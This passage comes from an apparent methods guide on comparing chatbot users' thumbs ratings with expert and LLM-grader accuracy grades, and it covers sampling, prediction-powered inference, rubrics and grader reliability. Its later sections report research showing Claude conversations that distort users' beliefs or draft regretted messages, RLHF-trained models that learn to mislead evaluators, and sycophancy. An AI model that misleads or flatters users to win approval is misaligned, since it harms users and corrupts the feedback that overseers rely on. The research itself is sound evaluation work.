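Users' choices about what to rate are harder to handle. Zhao and colleagues suspect that people rate mainly when they have strong reactions, and the mix of raters may also change over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users may send less feedback about basic failures, so that other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common in general use.

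Grading unrated answers shows how accurate they are, but not what users thought of them. The sensitivity of 51% applies only to errors that users chose to rate. The expert grades are compatible with users having disliked 10% of the 9,700 unrated errors, which would put the share for all errors at about 11%, or 70% of them, which would put it at 69%.

The range is similarly wide in real logs. At Amazon, where users rated about 3% of answers, the share of all answers that users would have liked could be anywhere from 0.5% to 97%. Even for the German rheumatology chatbots, which had a rating rate of 42.5%, the range is about 39% to 97%. Narrowing these ranges requires either more ratings or assumptions about the people who didn't rate.

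### Prompting users or modelling them

A product can ask users to rate a random selection of answers, so that users with strong reactions no longer decide which answers enter the sample. If experts grade the same answers, the team can estimate how often ordinary users give a thumbs-down to an answer that contains an error, which it cannot do from voluntary ratings.

Random prompts help only if most people respond. If 30% of prompted users rate and 80% of them press thumbs-up, the share of all prompted users who liked their answer could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. If 80% respond and the same share press thumbs-up, the range is 64% to 84%. Prompting may also change behaviour, since some users will click anything to dismiss the prompt and others will look at the answer more carefully. The team should keep prompted and voluntary ratings separate because they measure different things.

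Modelling does not require interrupting users to ask for ratings. One approach estimates each answer's chance of being rated from its topic, its length and the user's history, then weights the rated answers by the inverse of that chance. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a model on the rated answers to predict feedback from six quality scores assigned by a language model, then applied it to answers without ratings. After one update, user satisfaction appeared to rise in the voluntary ratings but fall in the modelled estimate.

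They attribute the difference to self-selection, but their method assumes that the link between quality scores and feedback is the same for rated and unrated answers. This fails if, among answers with identical scores, annoyed users are more likely to rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that all the methods it tests give biased estimates when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome itself. A model of who rates is therefore most useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on assumptions about users who don't rate.

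Estimating accuracy requires neither prompts nor models. Prompts are worth the trouble when the question is how well users in general recognise errors.

### Combining expert grades with machine grades

Expert time limits every design described so far. An LLM grader can grade the whole log cheaply, but its errors may bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two sources. The machine grades everything, the experts grade a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample provides a correction:

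estimated error rate = machine's error rate on the large set − (machine's error rate on the sample − experts' error rate on the sample)

Suppose an LLM grader marks 16.5% of the 97,540 unrated answers as wrong. On the 400 that experts also graded, it marks 64 (16%) as wrong, while the experts mark 40 (10%). The grader overstates the error rate by 6 percentage points on these answers, so subtracting 6 from 16.5 gives a corrected estimate of 10.5%.

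The correction removes the machine's bias, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Suppose the 64 flagged answers include 28 of the 40 real errors and 36 correct answers. The machine's grades then match the experts' on 88% of the sample, yet the formula above gives an interval of plus or minus 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 points from expert grades alone. The interval is wider because the machine's mistakes add more noise than its information removes.

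A refinement known as PPI++ solves this by adjusting how much the machine grades count:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + *λ* × (machine's rate on the large set − machine's rate on the sample)

The best value of *λ* depends on how strongly the two sets of grades correlate. Here it is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 10.2% and an interval of plus or minus 2.6 points. If the machine grades were useless, *λ* would be close to zero and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the expert grades.

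Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive that the share of expert grades saved is roughly the squared correlation between machine and expert grades. For two-way grades, this correlation is the phi coefficient. In the example phi is 0.49, so the saving is 24%, and 400 expert grades give the same precision as about 527 would without machine grades. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive a similar rule for comparing two systems, using the correlation between differences in their scores.

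The reduction in human grading is often modest. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. If people preferred each side equally often and the model's errors were balanced, that level of agreement would cut the number of human judgements needed by about 13%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that when the grading model is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert grades by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

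The basic form of the method requires experts to grade a random sample, so a team that over-samples thumbs-downs should apply it within each stratum and then weight the results. The team shouldn't tune the LLM grader on the same answers it uses for the correction, because the grader would then look more accurate than it is. Experts also need to grade answers from each new chatbot version. On a set of biology questions, Fiedler found that sharing a correction between two models could lead to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

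Thumbs ratings are even cheaper than the machine grades, but used in their place, they would save less than one expert grade in 400. This is because the squared correlation between getting a thumbs-down and being wrong is about 0.002 across all 100,000 answers in the example.

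## Producing expert grades that can serve as the standard

The calculations so far assume that every expert grade is right, but experts overlook errors and disagree about what counts as one. Depending on how these grading mistakes arise, they can make thumbs ratings look either less or more informative than they are.

### Writing the rubric

A grading question that combines accuracy with completeness can't measure accuracy alone. CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore, sent its answers to doctors and patient coordinators, who were asked only whether each answer was accurate and complete. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee et al., 2024) reports that these experts checked 91.71% of answers over 24 weeks and approved 84.52% of the medical ones. The rejected answers weren't necessarily false. In about 45% of all rejected answers, the chatbot had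 said it didn't know, and experts' corrections mostly added information. The share of medical answers containing a false statement was probably well below the 15% that experts rejected, but the data don't show how far below.

It is better to ask about each quality separately. Suppose an employee's company lets her carry over five days of leave if her manager approves by 1 December, and the chatbot answers, "You can carry over five days."

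| Judgement | Question for the grader | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | Are the claims that answer the question true? | Correct |
| **Completeness** | Is anything missing that this user needed? | Incomplete: no mention of approval or the deadline |
| **Safety** | Could someone who followed the answer come to harm? | Minor harm: she could lose the leave |
| **Tone** | Is the wording clear and suitable? | Good |

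Only the first row counts towards accuracy. The other rows help explain why a user might dislike a correct answer. The rubric also needs a rule for omissions that make an answer false. If the chatbot had written that the days carry over automatically, the answer would be wrong.

A score that combines accuracy with other qualities can reverse the accuracy ranking. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026), nine experts rated advice for office workers on five six-point scales. Standard health-education materials averaged 5.13 for medical accuracy, and Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, averaged 4.17. But Doubao scored higher on the average of all five scales (4.47 to 4.15), largely because the experts found it more useful and easier to understand.

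Safety needs its own grade because a mostly correct answer can still be dangerous. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, studied 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain. Their reviewers called an answer unsafe only if they could identify a plausible way it could cause harm, such as by omitting advice to seek urgent care. They found 28 unsafe answers, which two of the researchers later sorted into 10 minor, 12 moderate and 6 major cases.

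Graders need definitions of these severity levels before they start. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians received the World Health Organization's definitions of five levels, from no harm to death, and wrote a short reason for each label. Severity matters in a thumbs audit because users could catch most broken spreadsheet formulas but hardly any dangerous drug doses, and overall sensitivity could still be 50%.

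### What graders may look up

Graders should be able to look things up, since an expert working from memory may accept the same plausible error as the user. The team should list the permitted sources and have graders record the passage that settles each question. It should not allow graders to ask another chatbot, which might repeat the mistake.

Gu and colleagues wrote six expected elements for each of their 60 questions and locked the list the day before scoring began. A team grading real conversations can't prepare this way for every question, but its graders can write down the correct answer before reading the chatbot's.

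Experts should grade each answer against the sources that were current when the chatbot gave it. Suppose the company raises its limit from five days to eight in January. An answer of "five" from the previous October was correct when the employee rated it, so it should count as correct. The team therefore has to keep old versions of the policy. A separate field can record whether the answer is still true, for anyone who might reuse it.

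An answer can also be out of date when the chatbot gives it. One of the German rheumatology chatbots told a patient that no drugs in the JAK inhibitor class were specifically approved for a form of spinal arthritis. The answer matched the guideline the chatbot was using, but regulators had since approved some. Wilhelmi and colleagues graded correctness separately from agreement with the guideline, so an answer like this could be marked incorrect even though it agreed with the guideline.

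### Questions with more than one right answer

At the cataract hospital, one doctor approved advice to wait 10 days after surgery before washing one's hair, and another changed it to two weeks. If the rubric allows only one correct figure, the grade depends on which doctor is grading.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate possible actions from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A score of 7 or more meant a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less meant a doctor should avoid it. Actions scoring from 4 to 6 were uncertain, and a chatbot wasn't penalized for including or omitting them. The physicians could also mark actions as equivalent, so two chatbots that recommended different suitable antibiotics could both be right.

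An audit can simplify this rule by accepting any answer within the range that a recognised source supports. Some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, have no correct answer. Graders should mark these as not gradable, and the team should report how many it left out and how users rated them. Replies of "I don't know" also need their own category, because they contain no false claim but don't answer the question.

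### Hiding the rating and the model version

A grader who knows that a user disliked an answer may look harder for mistakes, which would inflate the agreement between grades and ratings. In medicine, *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, which assessed ways of classifying an autoimmune disease, found a similar problem. It rated one study at high risk of bias because the researchers knew the test result when they interpreted the reference standard.

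The user's next message can reveal the rating too, so graders should see the conversation only through the answer. They also shouldn't know which model version wrote the answer, in case they expect the newer one to be better. Shuffling answers from both versions into one list prevents a gradual change in the graders' standards from looking like a change in the model.

Graders may still recognise a model from its style. Gu and colleagues and *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* both warn of this, even though their graders weren't shown the models' names. A team can check by asking graders to guess the version after they finish grading. In *Publicly Accessible Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions About Spondylodiscitis*, the seven surgeons who graded the answers didn't know that AI had written them. Such thorough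 blinding is unusual. Only six of the 24 studies in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, a scoping review, clearly reported fully hiding the source from graders.

### Practice rounds and disagreements

Graders need to practise on answers that won't count towards the results. Gu and colleagues' five reviewers independently scored 25 practice answers and then discussed their differences, especially over whether an incomplete answer was also unsafe. Zhang's nine experts had a one-hour online meeting and three trial answers, which is less practice for a larger and more varied group.

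In the main round, two experts should grade each answer without seeing each other's grades. The team should lock those grades before anyone discusses them, because measures of agreement are meaningful only for independent judgements. A third expert can then settle disagreements after reading both graders' reasons and sources. The settled grade goes into the four-cell table.

Studies with larger panels often use a voting rule, and the choice of rule affects the result. Zhang counted an answer as potentially unsafe if at least two of the nine experts gave it a safety score of 3 or lower. Two of Doubao's 20 answers met that threshold, and four would have if one expert had been enough. Wu and colleagues were stricter and called an error severe only if all three physicians did. Teams should choose their rule before seeing any grades.

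If a team can't grade every answer twice, it can still measure agreement on part of the sample. Grading 800 answers once usually gives a better estimate of a correlation than grading 400 twice. A reasonable compromise is to grade 600 answers and give 200 of them to a second expert.

### How consistent graders have been

In *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (Cherif, Alagna and colleagues, 2026), seven clinicians graded 40 answers from four chatbots. They had written instructions, could not see the chatbots' names, and scored accuracy and comprehensiveness on separate four-point scales. The median accuracy score was 4, "completely correct", for most answers, but the clinicians' agreement on accuracy was no better than chance (kappa = −0.006).

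The kappa paradox explains part of this, since most of the scores were the same. The version of kappa used for several raters also normally counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. But some disagreement was substantial. For one chatbot's answer about medicines, the scores had a median of 2, a mean of 2.86 and a standard deviation of 1.07. Those figures are only possible if four of the seven clinicians chose 2, "partially correct", and three chose 4.

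The study supports the claim that these clinicians found the answers mostly accurate on average, but its scores can't be used to reliably identify which answers were wrong. A team that compared thumbs ratings with a single clinician's scores from this study would probably find almost no correlation, even if the users were excellent judges.

Zhang reports much better agreement, using the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, rather than from differences between raters or chance. It was 0.77 for accuracy and 0.93 for the average of the five scales, but the 0.93 fell when Zhang analyzed each source separately. The experts could consistently tell the chatbots' answers from the standard materials, but agreed less on which of one chatbot's answers were better.

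Zhang's design therefore supports comparisons between sources. A thumbs audit usually compares answers from one chatbot, so it needs to measure agreement on those answers. Zhang's study also can't connect expert grades to users' opinions, because the 654 office workers who tried the chatbot asked their own questions, while the experts graded answers to 20 fixed ones.

Gu and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.881 for accuracy. The detailed reference list and longer practice round may have raised this figure, but mixing five chatbots of different quality would also have raised it. Their accuracy scale also included completeness.

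The CataractBot study doesn't report how often experts agreed. Staff also left 25.14% of logistical questions unchecked, compared with 1.26% of medical ones. Its data best show how often staff could approve an answer without changing it. That share rose from 65.60% in the first four weeks to 84.62% in the final four, as the hospital added experts' corrections to the chatbot's knowledge base.

### What unreliable grades do to the result

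When grading errors are unrelated to thumbs ratings, they weaken the observed correlation by a predictable amount:

observed phi = true phi × √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between the grades of two equally good experts who make their mistakes independently. The 100,000-answer example had a phi of 0.27. With a reliability of 0.6, the team would observe a phi of 0.27 × √0.6, or about 0.21.

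Experts can be this unreliable and still seem very good. Suppose that, among the 2,460 rated answers, each expert marks 20% of the wrong ones correct and 2.5% of the correct ones wrong. Each would grade 95% of the answers correctly, and two experts would agree on 92% of them, but their grades would correlate at only 0.61.

| | Perfect grades | Unreliable grades |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked and graded wrong | 150 | 129 |
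| Disliked and graded correct | 360 | 381 |
| Liked and graded wrong | 150 | 165 |
| Liked and graded correct | 1,800 | 1,785 |
| **Phi** | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| **Odds ratio** | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| **Sensitivity** | 50% | 44% |
| **Share of thumbs-downs that are real errors** | 29% | 25% |
| **Error rate of rated answers** | 12.2% | 12.0% |

The error rate hardly changes because experts pass about as many wrong answers as they fail correct ones. Their grades can therefore give a good estimate of accuracy and still understate how well thumbs ratings track it.

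To correct the correlation, the team divides the observed phi by the square root of the reliability, so 0.21 becomes 0.27 again. It should report both figures, because the reliability estimate may be imprecise. The correction also doesn't help when the grades are very unreliable. With a reliability of 0.05, it would multiply both phi and its random error by about 4.5. It can't be used with a negative value like Cherif and colleagues' kappa.

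### When graders and users make the same mistake

The correction fails if experts and users are misled by the same things. A confident, well-written answer may earn a thumbs-up from the user and a pass from an expert who doesn't check it carefully. Suppose the experts again miss 20% of the 300 wrong answers, but all 60 are fluent answers that users liked. Then 90 liked answers appear wrong instead of 150. Phi rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and sensitivity from 50% to 63%, even though users are no better at spotting errors.

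Measuring agreement between the experts wouldn't reveal the problem. If the second expert missed the same 60 errors, the two would agree perfectly, and correcting for unreliability wouldn't change the inflated phi.

Writing down the correct answer before grading and having to cite a source both help keep experts from being swayed by an answer's style. The team can also test for this influence by planting errors, for example by changing "five days" to "ten days" in a fluent, correct answer and mixing it in with the others. If experts catch planted errors less often in polished answers than in clumsy ones, style is influencing their grades. The team should exclude the planted answers from the results.

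### When a language model can do the grading

LLM graders are most convincing when experts have already decided what a good answer contains. In Wu and colleagues' study, the LLM grader only had to match chatbots' advice to the physicians' list of actions. Its average kappa with the physicians was 0.804, slightly above the 0.784 among the physicians. But it was often too strict, counting an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

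High overall agreement can hide poor detection of errors. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a panel of three language models agreed with human labels on 80% of 300 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, but caught only 50.7% of the translations that contained errors. The models agreed with one another on 81% to 86% of translations, so using several of them did not replace a human check.

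A team should therefore measure how often an LLM grader passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these two rates to correct the grader's estimate of a chatbot's accuracy, with the same formula that turns a share of thumbs-downs into an error rate. For example, a grader might pass 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it passes 84% of a chatbot's answers, the corrected accuracy is (84% − 30%) / (90% − 30%), or 90%.

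A random sample works well for this purpose. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the interval in this example would be narrowest if the grader were checked on about six correct answers for every wrong one, and a random sample would contain nine for every wrong one. But a random sample would give only a rough idea of how well the grader detects errors. A sample of 300 would contain about 30 wrong answers. If the grader caught 21 of them, its detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 86%. At the same detection rate, 150 wrong answers would narrow the interval to about 63% to 77%.

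Wilhelmi and colleagues checked their LLM grader on 100 random answers and acknowledge that this provides little evidence about rare, dangerous errors. The grader marked 6% of the full log as incorrect, so a random 100 would contain only about six such answers. The team should therefore add a second sample with more errors, drawn from sources such as disliked answers and difficult topics. It can't rely only on answers the LLM marked as wrong, because those exclude every error the LLM missed. It also needs to weight the answers to correct for their different chances of selection, since errors that users noticed may be easier for the LLM to notice too.

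An LLM can also grade one model's answers much better than another's. Fiedler measured grading quality as the share of correct answers passed minus the share of wrong answers passed, so guessing scores 0 and perfect grading scores 1. On the biology questions where a shared correction proved misleading, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading the other's.

For a thumbs audit, the team should also compare the LLM grader's error rates on liked and disliked answers. Suppose it never marks a correct answer wrong, but catches 80% of the wrong answers users disliked and only 50% of those they liked. In the worked example, it would find 120 of the 150 disliked wrong answers and 75 of the 150 liked ones, so users would appear to have flagged 62% of errors instead of 50%. The team can correct for this by using separate error rates for the two groups, provided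 experts have graded enough wrong answers in each.

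## What studies have found about ratings and accuracy

No published study of a deployed chatbot appears to compare users' thumbs ratings with expert grades of the same answers. Less direct evidence comes from some researchers who reported ratings and quality separately for a deployed system, and from experiments in which people judged answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. In the experiments, people missed many errors on first reading but thought much less of a chatbot once they learned it was wrong.

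### Ratings in deployed systems

The German rheumatology study comes closest to a direct comparison. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with ten chatbots, each drawing on the clinical guideline for one disease. Patients liked 92.9% of the answers they rated. The LLM grader, which Wilhelmi and colleagues had adjusted using the rheumatologists' grades, marked 79.1% of all answers as fully correct, 14.9% as partially correct and 6.0% as incorrect.

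The 92.9 and 79.1 figures cover different sets of answers, and the article doesn't cross-tabulate ratings and grades, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't show how many errors patients overlooked. The totals are consistent with almost any relationship between ratings and correctness. The grader marked about 377 answers as incorrect. If patients disliked 190 of these and left the other 187 unrated, ratings would match grades perfectly and phi would be 1. If they instead liked all 377 and disliked only answers that were at least partly correct, phi would be about −0.11, counting partly correct answers as correct.

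The reasons patients gave for their dislikes make perfect agreement unlikely. Patients could choose "factual inaccuracy", but 125 of the 190 dislikes were for "insufficient" answers, so at most 65 were mainly about inaccuracy. If rated answers were incorrect as often as the rest, about 160 of them were incorrect, and patients complained of inaccuracy in at most 41% of those. The real share was probably lower, since the 65 also include any complaints about repetition, safety and tone. But some patients may have chosen "insufficient" for an answer that was also wrong, and the four-cell table would still count those dislikes as caught errors.

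The grader's mistakes add some uncertainty. On the 100 answers that two rheumatologists also graded, its agreement with them on correctness was 0.82 and 0.74 on Gwet's coefficient for ordered scales, but high values can hide missed errors. The grader was much stricter than the doctors on a separate scale for whether an answer was ready to give to patients. It gave its top mark to 21.9% of all answers, while the rheumatologists gave theirs to 93% and 86% of their sample. Comparing thumbs ratings with the grader's marks on this scale would make users look far too generous, mainly because the grader was too strict.

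A thumbs-up also doesn't seem to imply full trust. Of the 602 people who completed a separate questionnaire, 84.1% agreed the answers were easy to understand, but only 67.3% found them trustworthy. They weren't necessarily the same people who rated answers, so the gap between 67.3% and 92.9% may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

Wilhelmi and colleagues could produce the missing table with little extra work because every rated answer already has an LLM grade for correctness. Rheumatologists would still need to check a sample from each cell.

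*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) reports a similar positivity rate but different complaints for another kind of product, a tool that comments on grammar in essays by people learning English. Students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed and liked 543 of the 588 they rated (92.35%). Of the 22 dislikes with a recorded reason, 20 were for wrong comments and two were for badly highlighted text. A grammar comment makes one small claim about a sentence the student wrote, so there is less to dislike about its tone or completeness than with a page of medical advice. A thumbs-down on a grammar comment may therefore be a better sign of an error, although students can be mistaken about grammar too.

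The essay data are also limited. Only 259 students gave ratings, and ten heavy users gave a median of 18.5 ratings. The three versions of the tool had positivity rates of 90.0%, 93.1% and 95.2%, but a few enthusiastic or irritable students could explain differences of that size.

### Claude conversations that could mislead users

Sharma and colleagues had far more ratings, but they compared them with Claude's potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, not with its accuracy. In their study, published in January 2026, a language model classified 563,612 conversations with thumbs ratings and flagged those with moderate or severe potential for any of these three kinds of distortion. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her, call her husband "toxic", or write a complete message for her to send him. Across all the conversations,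 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up, and the share was higher for each of the three kinds of flagged conversation.

The results changed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Positivity stayed above the baseline if users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary, these users appeared to act on the beliefs and still rated the conversations favourably. But positivity was well below the baseline when users had made judgements or taken actions that seemed at odds with their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it.

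The result for false beliefs is the most relevant to accuracy. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a falsehood has no reason to press thumbs-down, even after acting on it. The low positivity for regretted actions is less surprising, because the classifier often identified those cases by expressions of regret. People who say during a conversation that they regret following Claude's advice are likely to dislike it.

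The flags don't measure accuracy, because Claude could get every fact right and still be flagged for making a personal decision for the user, or give the wrong leave allowance and not be flagged. In ordinary Claude traffic, only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. The study therefore shows that users can like conversations that mislead them about important matters, but it doesn't show how they rate everyday factual errors.

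Timing may explain part of the difference from the baseline. Flagged conversations became more common after May 2025, when users were also giving more thumbs-up overall. Monthly positivity rose from 73–76% in the last three months of 2024 to 81–84% from June 2025. Because the baseline covers the whole period, flagged conversations would look somewhat better liked even if users rated them the same as other conversations from that month. This effect could add at most about four percentage points. The mix of topics is a less likely explanation, since Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns in every subject area. The thumbs data also can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

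### Early experiments on missed errors

Researchers had seen people approve of wrong answers before these studies of deployed systems. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Twelve programmers who compared some of these answers with human ones preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time. They liked its thoroughness and polished writing. The 52% error rate comes from a 2023 model and doesn't apply to current ones, and twelve people are too few for a precise estimate of how often programmers miss errors.

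In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an answer's style affects how many errors people find in it. They instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those experts marked. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. If chatbot users behave the same way, a developer could raise the positivity rate by making answers sound more certain without making them more accurate.

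Training a model on human approval can unintentionally make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. After this training, their models were better at convincing time-limited evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18.3 points on programming.

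Later evidence on training is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training as a substitute for human judgement. They wrote 360 conversations that invited Claude to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make distortion much more or less common, although the thumbs data might have suggested a large increase. Developers had trained the model to score replies for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain the difference from the thumbs data. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has declined in successive models without disappearing.

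### Before and after learning the truth

A large experiment published in October 2026 shows how much ratings depend on whether people know an answer is wrong. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was correct. For instance, the correct plant answer advised letting the soil dry out, while the wrong one advised watering every day. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

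The table gives the difference between the average ratings for correct and wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Statisticians usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Rating on a five-point scale | Before learning the truth | After learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the answer** | 0.16 | Not asked |
| **Trust in the chatbot** | 0.08 | 1.94 |
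| **Overall impression of the chatbot** | 0.12 | 2.40 |

If we assume the ratings follow a bell curve, we can convert these differences into approximate AUCs. Before participants learned the truth, someone who had seen a correct answer would have a better impression of the chatbot than someone who had seen a wrong one about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, the figure would be about 95%. The thumbs ratings in the 100,000-answer example have an AUC of 0.67, which falls between the two.

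For some participants, the researchers also labeled the chatbot's confidence in each answer as high or low, regardless of whether the answer was correct. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, and so did being correct. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive wording, since in both studies people relied on how certain an answer seemed.

Learning whether an answer was correct lowered people's opinions of the chatbot more than it raised them. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average impression of the chatbot rose by 0.43 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.85 points if it was wrong. They had mostly assumed the answer was right, so they were surprised only when it was wrong.

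The experiment probably understates how well first ratings track accuracy and overstates how well later ratings do. Participants didn't have to act on the answers by watering a plant or taking a pill, so they had little reason to look anything up. Afterwards, the researchers told them whether the chatbot was right and asked them to rate it with that in mind. Chatbot users rarely find out so clearly. Everyone in the experiment also had to give a rating, while most chatbot users don't give one.

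### What satisfies people who can't check

If first impressions depend so little on correctness, something else must explain why people prefer some answers. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 191 US caregivers to evaluate 1,146 chatbot responses to questions about children's infections. The caregivers rated each response on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction.

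The caregivers initially said that accuracy and credibility mattered most, but usefulness had the strongest association with their satisfaction. With the other qualities held constant, each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction score by 2.53. The figure was 2.15 for thoroughness, 1.81 for accuracy and 1.75 for readability. The order isn't certain, because the 95% interval for usefulness (1.95 to 3.27) overlaps the one for accuracy (1.38 to 2.36).

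"Accuracy" in this survey meant only that a response seemed correct. Huang and colleagues left out qualities that require medical expertise to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines. A caregiver who believed a wrong dose would have given the response a high accuracy score. The 1.81 therefore shows that people prefer answers they believe, but not how satisfaction changes when an answer is wrong. Each person also gave all nine scores for a response, so a good general impression could have raised them all.

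The caregivers' comments support the idea that people mostly judge what they can see. Huang and colleagues sorted 415 negative comments into nine kinds of complaint, none of which was factual error. The most common complaints were that a response was too long (120 comments) or lacked detail (116). "Lack of detail" often meant that something specific was missing, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the advice made sense. The German patients who chose "insufficient" may have meant something similar, so longer answers might not have pleased them.

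### Ranking chatbots and finding errors

People may be better at telling which chatbot is more accurate than at finding individual errors. In *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, patients and specialists in China scored three sets of chatbot answers. The patients gave all three a median accuracy score of 5, while the specialists gave 5, 4 and 4. But when the researchers compared the full range of scores, not just the medians, both groups rated the same set as significantly more accurate than the other two.

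*Human vs. artificial intelligence* found a similar contrast among people with medical knowledge. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They preferred the physician's answer 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of the time, respectively. They agreed almost perfectly on which answers they preferred, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.943, but much less on which answers contained false information, with an alpha of 0.486.

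This is somewhat encouraging for developers who want to use ratings to compare model versions. However, the evaluators compared pairs of answers to the same question, while a chatbot user normally rates one answer alone. They were also comparing physicians' answers with those of a chatbot, in which they found many errors. Successive versions of the same chatbot will usually be much closer in quality, so raters will more easily miss a difference in accuracy, and a change in style will more easily outweigh it.

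### When ratings should track accuracy better

A user can only mark down an error that she knows about. In the 100,000-answer example, users pressed thumbs-down on 16.7% of the correct answers they rated. Suppose that they treat wrong answers the same way when they don't notice the error, and press thumbs-down 90% of the time when they do. If *k* is the share of rated wrong answers whose error the user knows about, then

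sensitivity = 0.9*k* + 0.167(1 − *k*)

| Share of errors known to the user | Sensitivity | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 0.06 |
| 45% | 50% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.45 |

The middle row matches the original example. Phi is about seven times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, although the chatbot's accuracy and the users' tastes are the same in every row. Expert users, checkable tasks and delayed ratings could all raise phi by increasing *k*.

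Expert users should recognise more errors in their own subject, but they are more likely to ask about things they are unsure of, where their advantage over other users is smaller. A personnel officer who knows the leave policy would see at once that an answer of "ten days" is wrong, but she has little reason to ask a chatbot about that policy.

The study of medication advice shows that evaluators with more expertise don't always find more errors. The beginner reported false information in 45.7% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. With so few evaluators, these differences could reflect how strict each person was rather than their level of training. The expert also reported errors in the physicians' answers most often, at 17.1% compared with the beginner's 5.7%. Ratings from professionals may therefore be unreliable, but a developer can check by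 comparing their sensitivity and specificity with those of other users' ratings on graded answers.

Checkable tasks help people rate accuracy only if they check the answers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the wrong physics answer included its working, which multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Anyone who remembered the formula could have spotted the error in seconds. Yet among participants who saw a confidence indicator, the gap in perceived accuracy between correct and wrong answers didn't differ significantly by topic. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study also missed many errors, even though people can often test a programming answer by running it.

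Ratings should be more informative when using the answer also tests it, as with the bookkeeper's broken formula, so an audit should group questions by what the user is likely to do next. "Coding" is too broad a category because it includes both commands that people run immediately and explanations that they only read. Even spreadsheet ratings will miss some errors, because a formula that runs but leaves out the last row is harder to notice.

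Delayed ratings give users time to discover whether an answer was right. The employee who pressed thumbs-up in October would probably press thumbs-down in January, after losing five days of leave. The large change in Warren and colleagues' results suggests that this knowledge could matter a great deal. But waiting doesn't help if users never discover the error. In the Claude study, people who sent a bad message often learned from the reaction that it was bad, while most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept them.

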